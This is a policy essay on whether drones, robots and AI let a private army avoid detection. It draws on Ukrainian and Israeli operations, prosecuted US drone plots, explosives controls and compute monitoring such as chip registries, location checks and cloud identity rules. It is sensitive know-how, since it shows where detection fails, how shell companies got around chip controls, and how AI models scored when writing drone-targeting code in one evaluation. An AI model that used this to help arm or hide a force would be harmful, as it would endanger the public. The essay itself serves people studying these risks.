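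Newer systems have improved on this somewhat. In August 2026, Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* reported that one pilot in the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group had run a raid by five bomber drones. The same month, Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* described combat swarms of three, eight or even 25 machines as significant but far from hundreds across a large battlefield. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* likewise reports that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, although current technology lets one person control 100 drones.

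Part of the gap exists because both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation, and both adapt quickly. Skill also matters, and Matlack and Gill (2026) cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. A private army in a peaceful country would probably meet little jamming and few defences, at least in its first attack. It might therefore get closer to the ratios from the trials than Ukraine's army has, so the Ukrainian numbers are a poor upper limit.

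### The autonomous attack near Chasiv Yar

Around the middle of 2024, ten Ukrainian drones carried out an attack with no operator after launch near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine. The attack became public only on 10 June 2026. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts that they killed at least two Russian soldiers.

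The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns the company that made the drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist his company had not repeated the trial.

People made the most important decision before the drones took off, when they chose an area in which they were willing to have the drones kill everyone. The software had to find people but didn't have to decide which of them were enemies. Choosing such an area is far easier at the front, where almost anyone in a particular field is a soldier, than in a city. Having to kill everyone in an area may not hold back a private army that wants to terrorise a neighbourhood, but it would be a serious problem for one that wanted to kill a president's guards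 and spare the officials it needed afterwards.

People did the rest of the work. They had designed and built the drones, brought them to the front and prepared them for launch. The drones sent back no video, so the crew couldn't know what they had hit unless somebody checked another way. The ten drones made only one flight, so they didn't have to recharge, rearm or respond to an enemy who had learned from the first attack. The test is good evidence that software can replace the operator for the length of a flight, but it provides almost no evidence about the other stages.

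A Russian attack in July 2026 suggests that this kind of autonomy was still unreliable two years later. Operators had programmed a drone to destroy a category of target, propane tanks, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, and the operators had no link through which to correct it in flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz.

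### Design, supply and repair

The number of designers hardly depends on the size of the force. Swarmer, whose software works with many types of drone, had 62 employees when it prepared to go public. Its customers can use the software without hiring any of them. Much of the underlying technology is also commercial or open source, and AI models can do some of what weapons engineers do. Design therefore still requires skilled people, but they don't necessarily have to work for the private army.

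Building drones is similar as long as the force can buy them finished. The workers who assemble them work for another company and may not know who the customer is. It is harder to get an unsuspecting supplier to fit weapons. A force that makes its own drones needs workers in proportion to the number it loses, which can be enormous in a real war. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

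A single FPV team in Ukraine often uses 10 to 15 drones a day. At that rate, ten teams would use 100 to 150 a day, and the lone owner with a thousand drones could supply them for about a week to ten days. After that, the owner would need more drones and somebody to fetch, check and arm them.

Transporting drones can take more planning than attacking with them. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine hit Russian bomber bases with 117 FPV drones that it had hidden deep inside Russia. The drones had partly autonomous software, but Militarnyi attributes the success mainly to logistics, deception, timing and 18 months of preparation. With better software, Ukraine would have needed fewer pilots, but it would still have had to get the drones to the bases.

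Machines can do some of the launching. During OFFSET, Sentien Robotics demonstrated a trailer that stored drones, charged them and moved them to launch pads on its roof. It had only two pads, so it suited a steady stream of flights better than a mass launch. More commonly, a person prepares each drone by hand.

The number of drones one person can prepare by hand depends on the deadline. Suppose each drone takes five minutes. One person could then prepare a hundred in a little over eight hours, but preparing them all within an hour would take nine people. Someone planning a single attack can use fewer people by doing much of the work weeks earlier, but a force that fights every day can't spread the work out this way.

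The amount of repair work depends on whether the machines are meant to be reused. A one-way drone needs no repair after use, and someone preparing a single strike can throw away the faulty ones. The owner of reusable machines must find faults, replace parts and test the repairs. Rubicon has separate platoons for repairing quadcopters and fixed-wing drones.

### Staffing a hundred drones

Suppose that a private army wants to fly 100 drones at once. It could have one operator for each drone, one for every ten, or none after launch. The builders, maintainers and other support staff stay the same in each case. The total then depends heavily on how many of them there are:

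| Support staff | One operator per drone | One operator per ten drones | No operator after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 107 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 200 | 110 | 100 |
| 220 | 320 | 230 | 220 |

The first row uses roughly the ratio from OFFSET, where 12 or 13 people other than the operator looked after 174 vehicles. The other rows use the low and high ends of the Ukrainian estimate, which are 1 and 2.2 other people per pilot.

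Having each operator fly ten drones instead of one cuts the number of operators by 90%, from 100 to 10. If the force also has 100 support staff, its total headcount falls by 45%, and removing the last ten operators brings the reduction to 50%. With 220 support staff, the corresponding reductions are 28% and 31%. Once one person can fly ten drones, full autonomy does little more to reduce the headcount of a force with many support staff.

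In the first row, by contrast, the total falls by 84% and then by 93%, because hardly anyone except the operators worked on the drones in the first place. But OFFSET's support staff looked after purchased machines for a few hours, without live weapons or combat losses, so the row is closer to one well-prepared strike than to a campaign. The Ukrainian rows describe a long war against a large army, and they count supporters per pilot, which isn't quite the same as supporters per drone. A private army would probably fall somewhere between OFFSET and the Ukrainian cases.

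These totals affect how easily the force can stay secret. At the earlier illustrative risk of 5% per person, forces of 200 and 100 people would both have more than a 99% chance of exposure. Cutting the total from 107 to 17 would lower the chance to 58%, and cutting it to seven would lower it to 30%. Autonomy therefore helps a private army hide mainly if its support staff is already small, or if the mechanics don't know what they are working on.

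### Striking and holding ground

A drone strike lasts minutes, and the drones don't have to stay afterward. Holding ground means keeping others out of a place for as long as its owner wants it, which takes more people than it might seem, even without fighting. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. This is also true when the work is done from a screen. One person may be able to supervise a hundred robots at once, but supervising them around the clock still takes more than four people.

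Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres in some sectors of Ukraine's front. They can do this because drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery do much of the work that infantry used to do. Many others behind them operate and supply the machines. Ukraine adopted this system partly because it was short of soldiers, with many frontline units at 50% to 60% of their intended strength.

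Units in Ukraine have used ground robots disproportionately to carry supplies, according to the military analyst Jack Watling, quoted in Defense One (2025). Some robots carry guns, and one Ukrainian unit reported that a remotely controlled robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for 45 days, but its crew had to service and rearm it roughly every two days. A robot like that can stop people from crossing a field, but it can't search a cellar or tell whether someone at the door of a house lives there.

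Researchers have long wanted robots to take over guard duty. In *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, Young and Kott (2016) proposed that a platoon that had just cleared a building could leave three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors to secure it, instead of the usual squad of soldiers. The robots would have to patrol several floors with poor radio contact and distinguish enemies from friendly soldiers and civilians. Cameras and recognition software have improved greatly since then, but an opponent can still try to fool the sensors or block a staircase.

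Humanoid robots could eventually help with this, because they can in principle use the stairs, doors and tools that people use. In late 2026 they still mostly did repetitive jobs in factories and warehouses, such as moving boxes and parts, and had no established role in combat. A company that owned thousands of them could not assume they could take and hold a building against armed opponents.

Controlling a population is harder still. Cameras can follow people and drones can threaten them, so a gang might need fewer gunmen than it does now to extort money from a town. But a ruler also wants people to keep working, pay taxes and report opponents. That requires someone to question suspects and settle disputes, and residents can lie to a machine or wait until it breaks down.

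Some private armies would never need to do any of this. The Equatorial Guinea plotters presumably expected the existing soldiers and officials to obey the new president. Drones might have done much of the shooting, but the plotters would still have needed people to bring the new president to the capital and persuade the army to accept him.

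## What can still be seen when few people are recruited or trained?

Automation does much more to hide an armed force's fighters than its equipment, which the owner still has to buy, arm, store and move. Some of this work leaves more traces than it would for a traditional force. The table compares an automated force with a traditional one that could do similar damage.

| Signal | Effect of automation | What investigators could still notice |
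|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Weakens it | A search for builders, mechanics and perhaps pilots |
| Training | Removes most of it and moves the rest | Practice on simulators, by video or abroad |
| Arms purchases | Moves them | Large orders for drones and parts instead of rifles |
| Explosives | Strengthens the signal | Purchases, thefts, smuggling and accidents |
| Money | Weakens it | Payments to suppliers, but few wages |
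| Premises | Moves them | A workshop or warehouse instead of a camp |
| Test flights | Strengthens the signal | Repeated flights and crashes |
| Radio emissions | Strengthens the signal, until the drones no longer need a link | Control signals and video from piloted drones |
| Transport | Moves it | Goods vehicles instead of groups of men |

Most of these traces look like ordinary business. Buying a hundred drones is less suspicious than buying a hundred rifles, because the buyer may be an ordinary customer. Police therefore often need another reason to investigate him, and in two recent American cases that reason was unrelated to drones.

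### How police learned of two drone plots

In 2024 Skyler Philippi, who lived near Columbia, Tennessee, told a paid FBI informant that he wanted to commit a mass shooting at a YMCA. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2024), a second informant then befriended Philippi and introduced him to undercover FBI employees. In September he told them that he wanted to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville. By then the FBI had known about him for about three months.

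Philippi had studied earlier attacks on substations and concluded that rifles did too little damage. He wanted to build the drone himself so that the police wouldn't detect it, and he estimated that the parts would cost about $150. But he asked the undercover employees to buy the parts and relied on them for the plastic explosive C-4. When the drone he had built gave him trouble, he asked them for another. Agents arrested him on 2 November beside a drone that was switched on and what he believed was a live bomb. The Justice Department announced that he later pleaded guilty.

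His plan produced several of the signals in the table. He bought black powder, scouted substations and made a test flight in an open area on the afternoon of the planned attack. Probably none of these would have led police to him if he hadn't already talked about a shooting.

The second plot involved more people. Prosecutors allege that a group planned to attack an Ultimate Fighting Championship event at the White House on 14 June 2026. The plan was for drones with explosives to drive the crowd out on one side, toward waiting snipers. According to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*, police first heard of the plot because the parents of one member, a 19-year-old in Ohio, were worried about his weapons purchases and online activity. Investigators then used his phone to find the others.

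ABC News' *Total of 8 suspects now indicted in alleged plot* (2026) reported that a grand jury had indicted eight men by July. Two pleaded not guilty that month, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

The group had recruited online. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an FBI agent described a chat with about 19 people on the young man's phone, along with smaller groups of four or five. Online chats let organisers find people without visiting a hotel bar full of old comrades, as the Equatorial Guinea recruiters did, but they leave a written record, and in this case one phone was enough to identify several members.

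One member allegedly wanted five teams of three, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone operator. Autonomous drones would have replaced the five operators, leaving ten people. The police would probably have received the same warning, because the parents were worried about weapons, not drones. If the plot had used only machines, the parents might have seen no rifles, but they might still have worried about what he was reading and writing.

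Police found both of these plots, and the plots they find may well be the careless ones. In Philippi's case, the undercover employees also supplied so much that it is hard to know how far he would have got alone. Still, both cases fit the older evidence that informants and relatives produce most leads, and neither depended on a sensor or a database of drone sales.

### Armed groups still want people who can fly

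Real drone plots still involve recruitment, partly because full autonomy is not yet reliable and partly because somebody has to make the equipment work. The alleged White House group had a member with experience building and flying drones. Another member allegedly received $100 for petrol to drive from California to Washington, D.C., and collect "the drone operator" on the way.

Criminal groups with much more money apparently want trained people too. In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Mexican intelligence had warned Ukraine about volunteers with links to drug cartels who had allegedly joined its foreign units to learn to fly FPV drones. Ukrainian counterintelligence had reportedly opened an investigation. The report relied on unnamed officials, so it is weak evidence of how many such volunteers there were. But the plan would make sense for a cartel, because Ukraine's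 army had better instructors and far more combat experience than any criminal group.

If the report is right, the visible signs of training have moved abroad. Neighbours in Mexico would hear nothing, but the volunteer would have to cross borders, give a name to a foreign army and spend months among soldiers who might become suspicious of him. Mexican police could use that information only if Ukraine shared it, and a cartel could respond by sending people with no criminal record.

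One returning pilot could also teach many others, so catching most of the volunteers might not help much. Better software would reduce the need for pilots, but probably not for people who understand batteries, fuses and radio equipment. Those people are harder to recognise as recruits because they can learn almost everything they need to know in a civilian job.

### Why explosives remain a bottleneck

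A drone without a warhead can watch people, frighten them or crash into them, but it can't do much damage to a building or an armoured car. Software can't replace the explosive. The amount of explosive needed also rises with the number of drones, because each one-way drone uses up its warhead when it attacks.

Philippi eventually asked for three pounds of C-4 for his one drone. At the same load, one person with a thousand drones would need about 1.4 tonnes. That person could use much less if the aim were only to kill people in the open, but even a tenth would be about 140 kilograms, far more than a private person can easily explain.

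Explosives controls give investigators leads at several points. In the United States, anyone acquiring explosives needs a federal licence or permit, and applicants must pass a background check. Sellers keep records, and licence holders must report thefts and losses within 24 hours. An unlicensed buyer therefore has to lie to a dealer, steal from someone who must report it, or find a criminal supplier, who may be an undercover agent, as in Philippi's case.

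The European Union also monitors sales of chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Regulation 2019/1148 restricts private buyers' access to certain chemicals above set concentrations and requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious because the customer can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual amount or insists on paying in cash. The report goes to a national contact point, and police can compare the customer's name with other information they have.

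Such reports can expose someone acting alone. In 2011 an American chemical supplier became suspicious of an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and reported it to the FBI. The freight company handling the delivery was also suspicious and called the authorities. Agents then found his bomb-making plans, and a jury convicted him the following year. He had no accomplices who could inform on him, so the warning came from the two companies rather than from a nervous recruit, as it might have in a larger group.

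Home production weakens these controls. Someone who makes explosives from common products never applies for a permit, and can spread the purchases over many shops so that no seller notices anything odd. Philippi mentioned a homemade explosive as an alternative to C-4. But making explosives can cause fumes, fires and injuries, and the danger grows with the quantity. Home production therefore undermines the controls more for a plot with one or two drones than for an army with a thousand.

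The law has gaps even for finished products. American rules exempt up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder if the buyer wants it for antique firearms. That may be how Philippi got his within two weeks of offering to buy it. The FBI later recorded the manufacturer's name and lot number from the bag. Such markings can help police trace a purchase once they have the bag, but they don't alert anyone at the time of sale.

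Smugglers avoid the licensing system. *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) notes that Indian border forces regularly intercept drones bringing small arms, ammunition and explosives from Pakistan, and that Iran supplies armed groups in the Middle East with complete drones. A private army backed by a friendly government may never approach a dealer. A mining or demolition company can hold a valid permit and order large quantities of explosives for its normal work, so inspectors would have to compare what it bought with what it used.

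Gun-carrying robots use up ammunition as soldiers do, but the need for it limits a private army only where the law restricts its supply. A British firearms certificate limits how much ammunition the holder may buy and keep, while American federal law requires no licence for most private purchases. Prosecutors say the young man in Ohio had amassed thousands of rounds, and it was apparently his parents who raised the alarm.

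### Money, workshops and test flights

Small drone plots cost too little for banks to notice. Philippi contributed $150 towards the C-4. In the White House case, the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* quotes an alleged message that "$1300 gets us the drones and the charges". American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, far more than either plot seems to have spent on its drones.

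An army of a thousand FPV drones at $500 each would cost half a million dollars, nearly three times what Mann's group agreed to pay for its weapons in 2004. But the owner would save on wages, which are one of the more revealing costs of a traditional force because they go to many people who may have military or criminal records. An automated force's bank might see only a few large payments to electronics companies. Those payments alone would look like an investment in a drone business, though registration rules and controls on parts could make the purchases more informative.

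Premises are also harder to recognise. A thousand drones need shelves, chargers and workbenches, which fit into an ordinary warehouse. The landlord won't see seventy men who look like soldiers, though he may notice large deliveries or worry about batteries catching fire.

An autonomous drone needs more testing than a piloted one because no pilot can correct small faults during the flight, and the extra testing is harder to hide. Simulators can catch some errors, but they can't show whether a real camera works in the rain or a real motor overheats, so the owner needs repeated flights and will probably have crashes. Unarmed test flights look like a hobby or a delivery trial, but a test with a live warhead is much more conspicuous, and an owner who skips it can't be sure that the weapon works.

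Radio emissions can reveal drones while they are in use. A piloted drone normally exchanges control signals and video with its operator by radio, and receivers near a likely target can detect these signals. An army of remote-controlled drones therefore emits more radio signals than an army of people. A drone doesn't emit these signals if its pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable or if it makes all its own decisions, so governments could spend heavily on radio sensors that work mainly against less advanced groups.

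### Two strikes from inside hostile countries

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with drones launched from lorries parked nearby. The preparations lasted 18 months, but Russian police did not find the drones or their launch cabins before the attack.

Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a married couple did much of the work on the ground. Artem and Kateryna Tymofeyev, a DJ and a tattoo artist, were living in Chelyabinsk, a city in the Urals. The SBU tested them with a polygraph, then had them set up companies, rent warehouses and buy vehicles. They assembled 150 drones and eight wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control. According to RBC-Ukraine, the SBU instructed its agents by video link.

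Nearly all the visible activity in Operation Spiderweb belonged to a plausible business. The cover was a logistics company that owned five lorries, and its hired drivers also carried ordinary goods, according to Ukrinform's *SBU created logistics company in Chelyabinsk for Operation Spiderweb*. The SBU's head said the office and warehouse were within a block of the regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. FSB officers could presumably have walked past every day without seeing anything illegal.

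The drivers didn't know what they were carrying. One of them saw that a cabin roof had shifted, looked inside and found the drones, though the explosives weren't visible. He called Artem Tymofeyev, who, with help from the head of the SBU, told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The driver believed the story and got a local tractor driver to help him repair the roof.

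That incident shows a weakness in the simple exposure model, which treats reporting as a single step. A person has to notice something, understand that it matters and decide to call the police, and then the police have to act. The driver noticed something but chose to call his employer instead of the police.

Another driver complained of electrical problems in a cabin and then stopped answering his phone. The SBU later learned that a fire and explosion had killed him. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the planned strike on a fifth air base, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way there. This was probably the same incident. Explosives were the part of the plan most likely to expose it by accident, but they didn't expose it in time to stop it.

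The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* lists four airfields that the drones attacked. Everyone involved had left Russia before the launch, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, and the Tymofeyevs had crossed into Kazakhstan four days earlier. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian warehouse reportedly storing Ukrainian drones raided by security forces* (2025) reported that Russian forces raided the suspected warehouse on the evening of the attack and found it empty.

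Full autonomy would have changed little for the Russian police. It would have removed the pilots, but they had done their months of training outside Russia. The operation would still have needed the couple, some covert helpers and the drivers, who were the people the police could reach. A private army could similarly use remote control to keep its pilots out of police reach before software makes them unnecessary.

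Israel did something similar less than two weeks later. On 13 June 2025, at the start of its war with Iran, it used drones and other weapons that its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had smuggled into Iran. Israeli officials said that the operation had taken years to plan and that explosive drones from a secret base near Tehran had attacked missile launchers. In the following days, Iranian police announced that they had found drones and explosives, again after the attack had begun.

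The Israeli operation needed more people on the ground than Spiderweb did. ProPublica later reported that about 70 commandos, whom Mossad had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries, attacked air defences and missile launchers. The force on Mann's aircraft in 2004 was about the same size. A plot this large can evidently succeed if a capable service selects the recruits, trains them abroad and keeps them apart.

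State intelligence services ran both operations, with military explosives, professional smugglers, false identities and, in Ukraine's case, experienced combat pilots. The SBU could also check whether its drivers had links to the Russian security services. A militia or cartel could copy the front company and the lorries much more easily than that support. But Russia and Iran were on guard against a known enemy, while a private army in a peaceful country might face police who weren't looking for such an operation.

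Transport can still reveal an attack at the last moment. On 27 September 2026, British authorities detained a group of men after somebody spotted three suspicious vans heading for RAF Fairford, an air base that American bombers were using. Sisak, Neumeister and Tucker (2026) report in *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* that American prosecutors later linked the plot to Iranian operatives. Police may have had other intelligence, and the case is still unresolved. But three vans near a bomber base are much easier to notice than one lorry among thousands on a motorway, so watching the area around likely targets may work better than inspecting all traffic.

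### Do materials still hold builders back?

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, doubts that such obstacles will last long. He argues that drones meant for mass killing face "few barriers remaining to mass deployment", mainly because an attacker who will kill anyone doesn't need software that can tell enemies from friends or find the weak point of a tank. Software that could tell enemies from friends was also unnecessary near Chasiv Yar.

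Choussat supports this with existing products. Drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people since at least 2022, and a chip that guides an FPV drone during the last part of its flight costs about $500. The indoor drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, but he thinks a disposable version could use much cheaper sensors because it wouldn't have to return. The other components are sold worldwide, and sanctions haven't kept them out of Russia.

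This is good evidence that the parts exist and that prices are falling, but weaker evidence that a private group can put them together. Choussat acknowledges that somebody still has to fit the guidance, sensors and payload into a small machine, and he gives no example of a non-state group that has built an autonomous swarm. He expects rogue states to benefit most. He suggests that terrorists could get large numbers of drones through smuggling or state sponsorship, which implies that building them without help may be difficult.

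Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concludes in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that AI is removing the shortage of weapons engineers, but that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain "an important constraint for now".

Its experiments support the first half of that sentence. Each AI model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, flew it, studied the results and tried again, with 12 launches in each trial. The best model, Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of launches. Across all nine settings, some with camouflage, decoys or an evasive driver, it succeeded in 20%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 15% on the easiest setting and 1.6% overall. Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, because a real builder would have internet access and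 could fix some of the model's mistakes.

None of the tests measured how hard it is to obtain a motor, a workshop or a kilogram of explosive, so the judgement about materials is plausible background rather than an experimental finding.

The prosecuted plots are the better evidence on that point, and they support Anthropic's position. Philippi could easily find instructions for a drone, but he couldn't keep his own working and depended on the FBI for his main explosive, three pounds of C-4. Better AI advice might have fixed the drone, but it wouldn't have given him the C-4. The White House group talked of making as many armed drones as possible and had at least one 3D printer. By the time of the arrests, investigators had found guns and marked maps, but DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the complaints described no confirmed explosive drones.

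These were amateurs with very little money, so their failures are weak evidence of what a cartel or a wealthy company could do. A cartel already has smugglers and may be able to buy military explosives from corrupt soldiers. For a group like that, or one with a government sponsor, the remaining barriers could be as low as Choussat fears. A rich owner without such contacts could buy the drones and hire engineers, but would still have to get hundreds of kilograms of explosives from someone who might report the order.

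## Can monitoring of computing power reveal an armed force?

Monitoring computing power could expose someone who trained a very large AI model, but it would almost certainly miss a private army with a thousand drones. The software that recognises targets for a small drone takes so little computing that the drone's owner could produce it on a gaming PC. Thousands of AI agents doing an armed force's office work are a harder case, because they need more chips than most individuals would ever buy but no more than many technology companies already have.

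People who work on AI policy call this computing power "compute" and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations. Some goes into training, which produces an AI model, and the rest into inference, or running the finished model.

### Why large AI sites are hard to hide

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data or code, but chips are physical objects that a seller can count or refuse to supply. A handful of companies design the best chips, and very few factories can make them.

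A large training run also needs many chips in one place. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second but does perhaps 3×10^14 in practice. At the lower speed, one H100 would need about a thousand years to reach the threshold. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need nearly 4,000, costing around $100 million. With cooling, they would draw more than five megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. The electricity company would know about such a site, and aerial photographs would probably show the cooling equipment.

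Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the visibility of frontier training depends on its need for many thousands of advanced chips, which could change. Even now, a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether they are used to train a customer-service chatbot or to plan a coup.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would work much like a vehicle register. The maker gives each chip an identity, the buyer reports where it is, both report any resale, and inspectors compare the records with the chips they find. Such a comparison can reveal large discrepancies, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about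 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but it gave investigators something specific to ask about.

Location checks can find a missing chip without a visit. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

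For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of three researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, who had compared five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and these timed signals met all of their criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also concludes that timed signals are feasible and fairly cheap, and that they are more useful alongside a central registry.

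The proposed US Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after an indictment over chips allegedly diverted to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The Act was still not law in early December.

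*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose timed signals, periodic audits or other methods. Rehman objects that periodic audits, unlike surprise inspections, give a cheat time to move the chips. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, in effect creating a registry.

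The chip industry's American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could track chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

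The bill's scope limits its use for finding a private army more than its technology does. It covers chips that go to foreign countries, and the checks are meant to show whether someone has diverted them to "destinations of concern". It would not cover a militia leader in Ohio who bought chips from an American dealer. As an opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues, a chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it, because a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

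### Identity checks on cloud customers

Someone who rents chips from a cloud company doesn't have to own or import any. An identity check would require the company to find out who the customer is, who owns the customer and who is paying, much as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it hadn't finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

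The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a narrower rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round limits on chip sales by renting chips in third countries.

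Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power, to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to around 760 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

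Cloud companies have a strong reason to learn where their biggest customers are based, but no similar reason to ask what an American or German customer is doing, however many chips it rents.

Megaspeed's history also suggests that paperwork checks are easy to pass. In November 2023 a newly created Singaporean company became Megaspeed's owner, and four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence, because it was a Singaporean company on paper. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) gives this account, and adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia had put it on an internal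 "do not sell" list. Nvidia's chief executive testified that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The investigation is still open, but the owner of a private army could set up a shell company in the same way.

### Reporting thresholds and workload reports

Under a reporting threshold, developers must tell the government about large training runs. The developer adds up the operations it has used or plans to use and files a report if the total exceeds the limit. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations. This duty has applied since August 2025.

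President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a similar federal rule, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold, but it mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

The European rule would not cover a drone's targeting software even if the software needed far more computing power, because a model that only finds vehicles in pictures isn't general-purpose. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them, and it is unclear how a court would apply that exclusion to an illegal army.

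Workload reports would come closer to showing what the chips are doing. The data centre would record a few facts about each large job, such as how many chips worked together, for how long, and whether the pattern looked like training or inference. A regulator would receive this summary, with a cryptographic proof that nobody had altered it, but would never see the customer's data or model. Sastry and colleagues list the idea among possible policies, though they disagree about which of those would be desirable. It was still a proposal in 2026. Because the report would leave out the data, a regulator couldn't distinguish a job that trained a model to recognise soldiers from one that trained it to recognise cows.

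### How much computing does a drone force need?

Suppose that the owner wants a small model that finds people and vehicles in a video picture. Training it might take about 10^11 operations per image. If the training set has 100,000 images and the model goes through all of them 300 times, the total is:

10^11 × 100,000 × 300 = 3 × 10^18 operations

The EU's threshold is more than three million times the amount of computation this job needs. One H100 could do it in about three hours, for around $10 in rent. A good gaming card could do it in less than a day.

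The inputs are rough, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion. Even with a hundred times as many images and a hundred full training runs, the total computation would be about 1/300 of the threshold. The owner could use even less by starting from a free model that already recognises people and cars.

Once the drones are flying, they do their computing on board. Running the trained model takes about a third as many operations per image as training it. At 30 images a second, each drone would do about 10^12 operations a second, which a chip costing a few hundred dollars can handle. A thousand drones flying for 20 minutes would do about 1.2×10^18 operations, less than half as many as the training run.

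AI agents need much more computing power. A large language model with 100 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text) does about 2×10^11 operations per token (a word or part of one). If each agent reads and writes 100 tokens a second, and an H100 chip performs 2×10^14 useful operations a second on this kind of work, one chip can support ten agents. Real systems vary widely, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

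| Task | Computing needed | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | At least 10^25 operations | Nearly 4,000 for 100 days |
| Running 10,000 AI agents | 2×10^17 operations a second | 1,000 for as long as they work |
| Running 100 AI agents | 2×10^15 operations a second | 10 for as long as they work |
| Training a small vision model | 3×10^18 operations | 1 for about three hours |
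| Flying 1,000 drones for 20 minutes | 1.2×10^18 operations | None, because the drones carry their own chips |

Lowering the threshold far enough to cover the vision model would be unworkable. A gaming card can do 10^18 operations in about six hours, so students, farmers and hobbyists would all have to file reports. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute to govern AI, recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They also say that small systems that could do great harm, such as specialised military AI, probably need other approaches.

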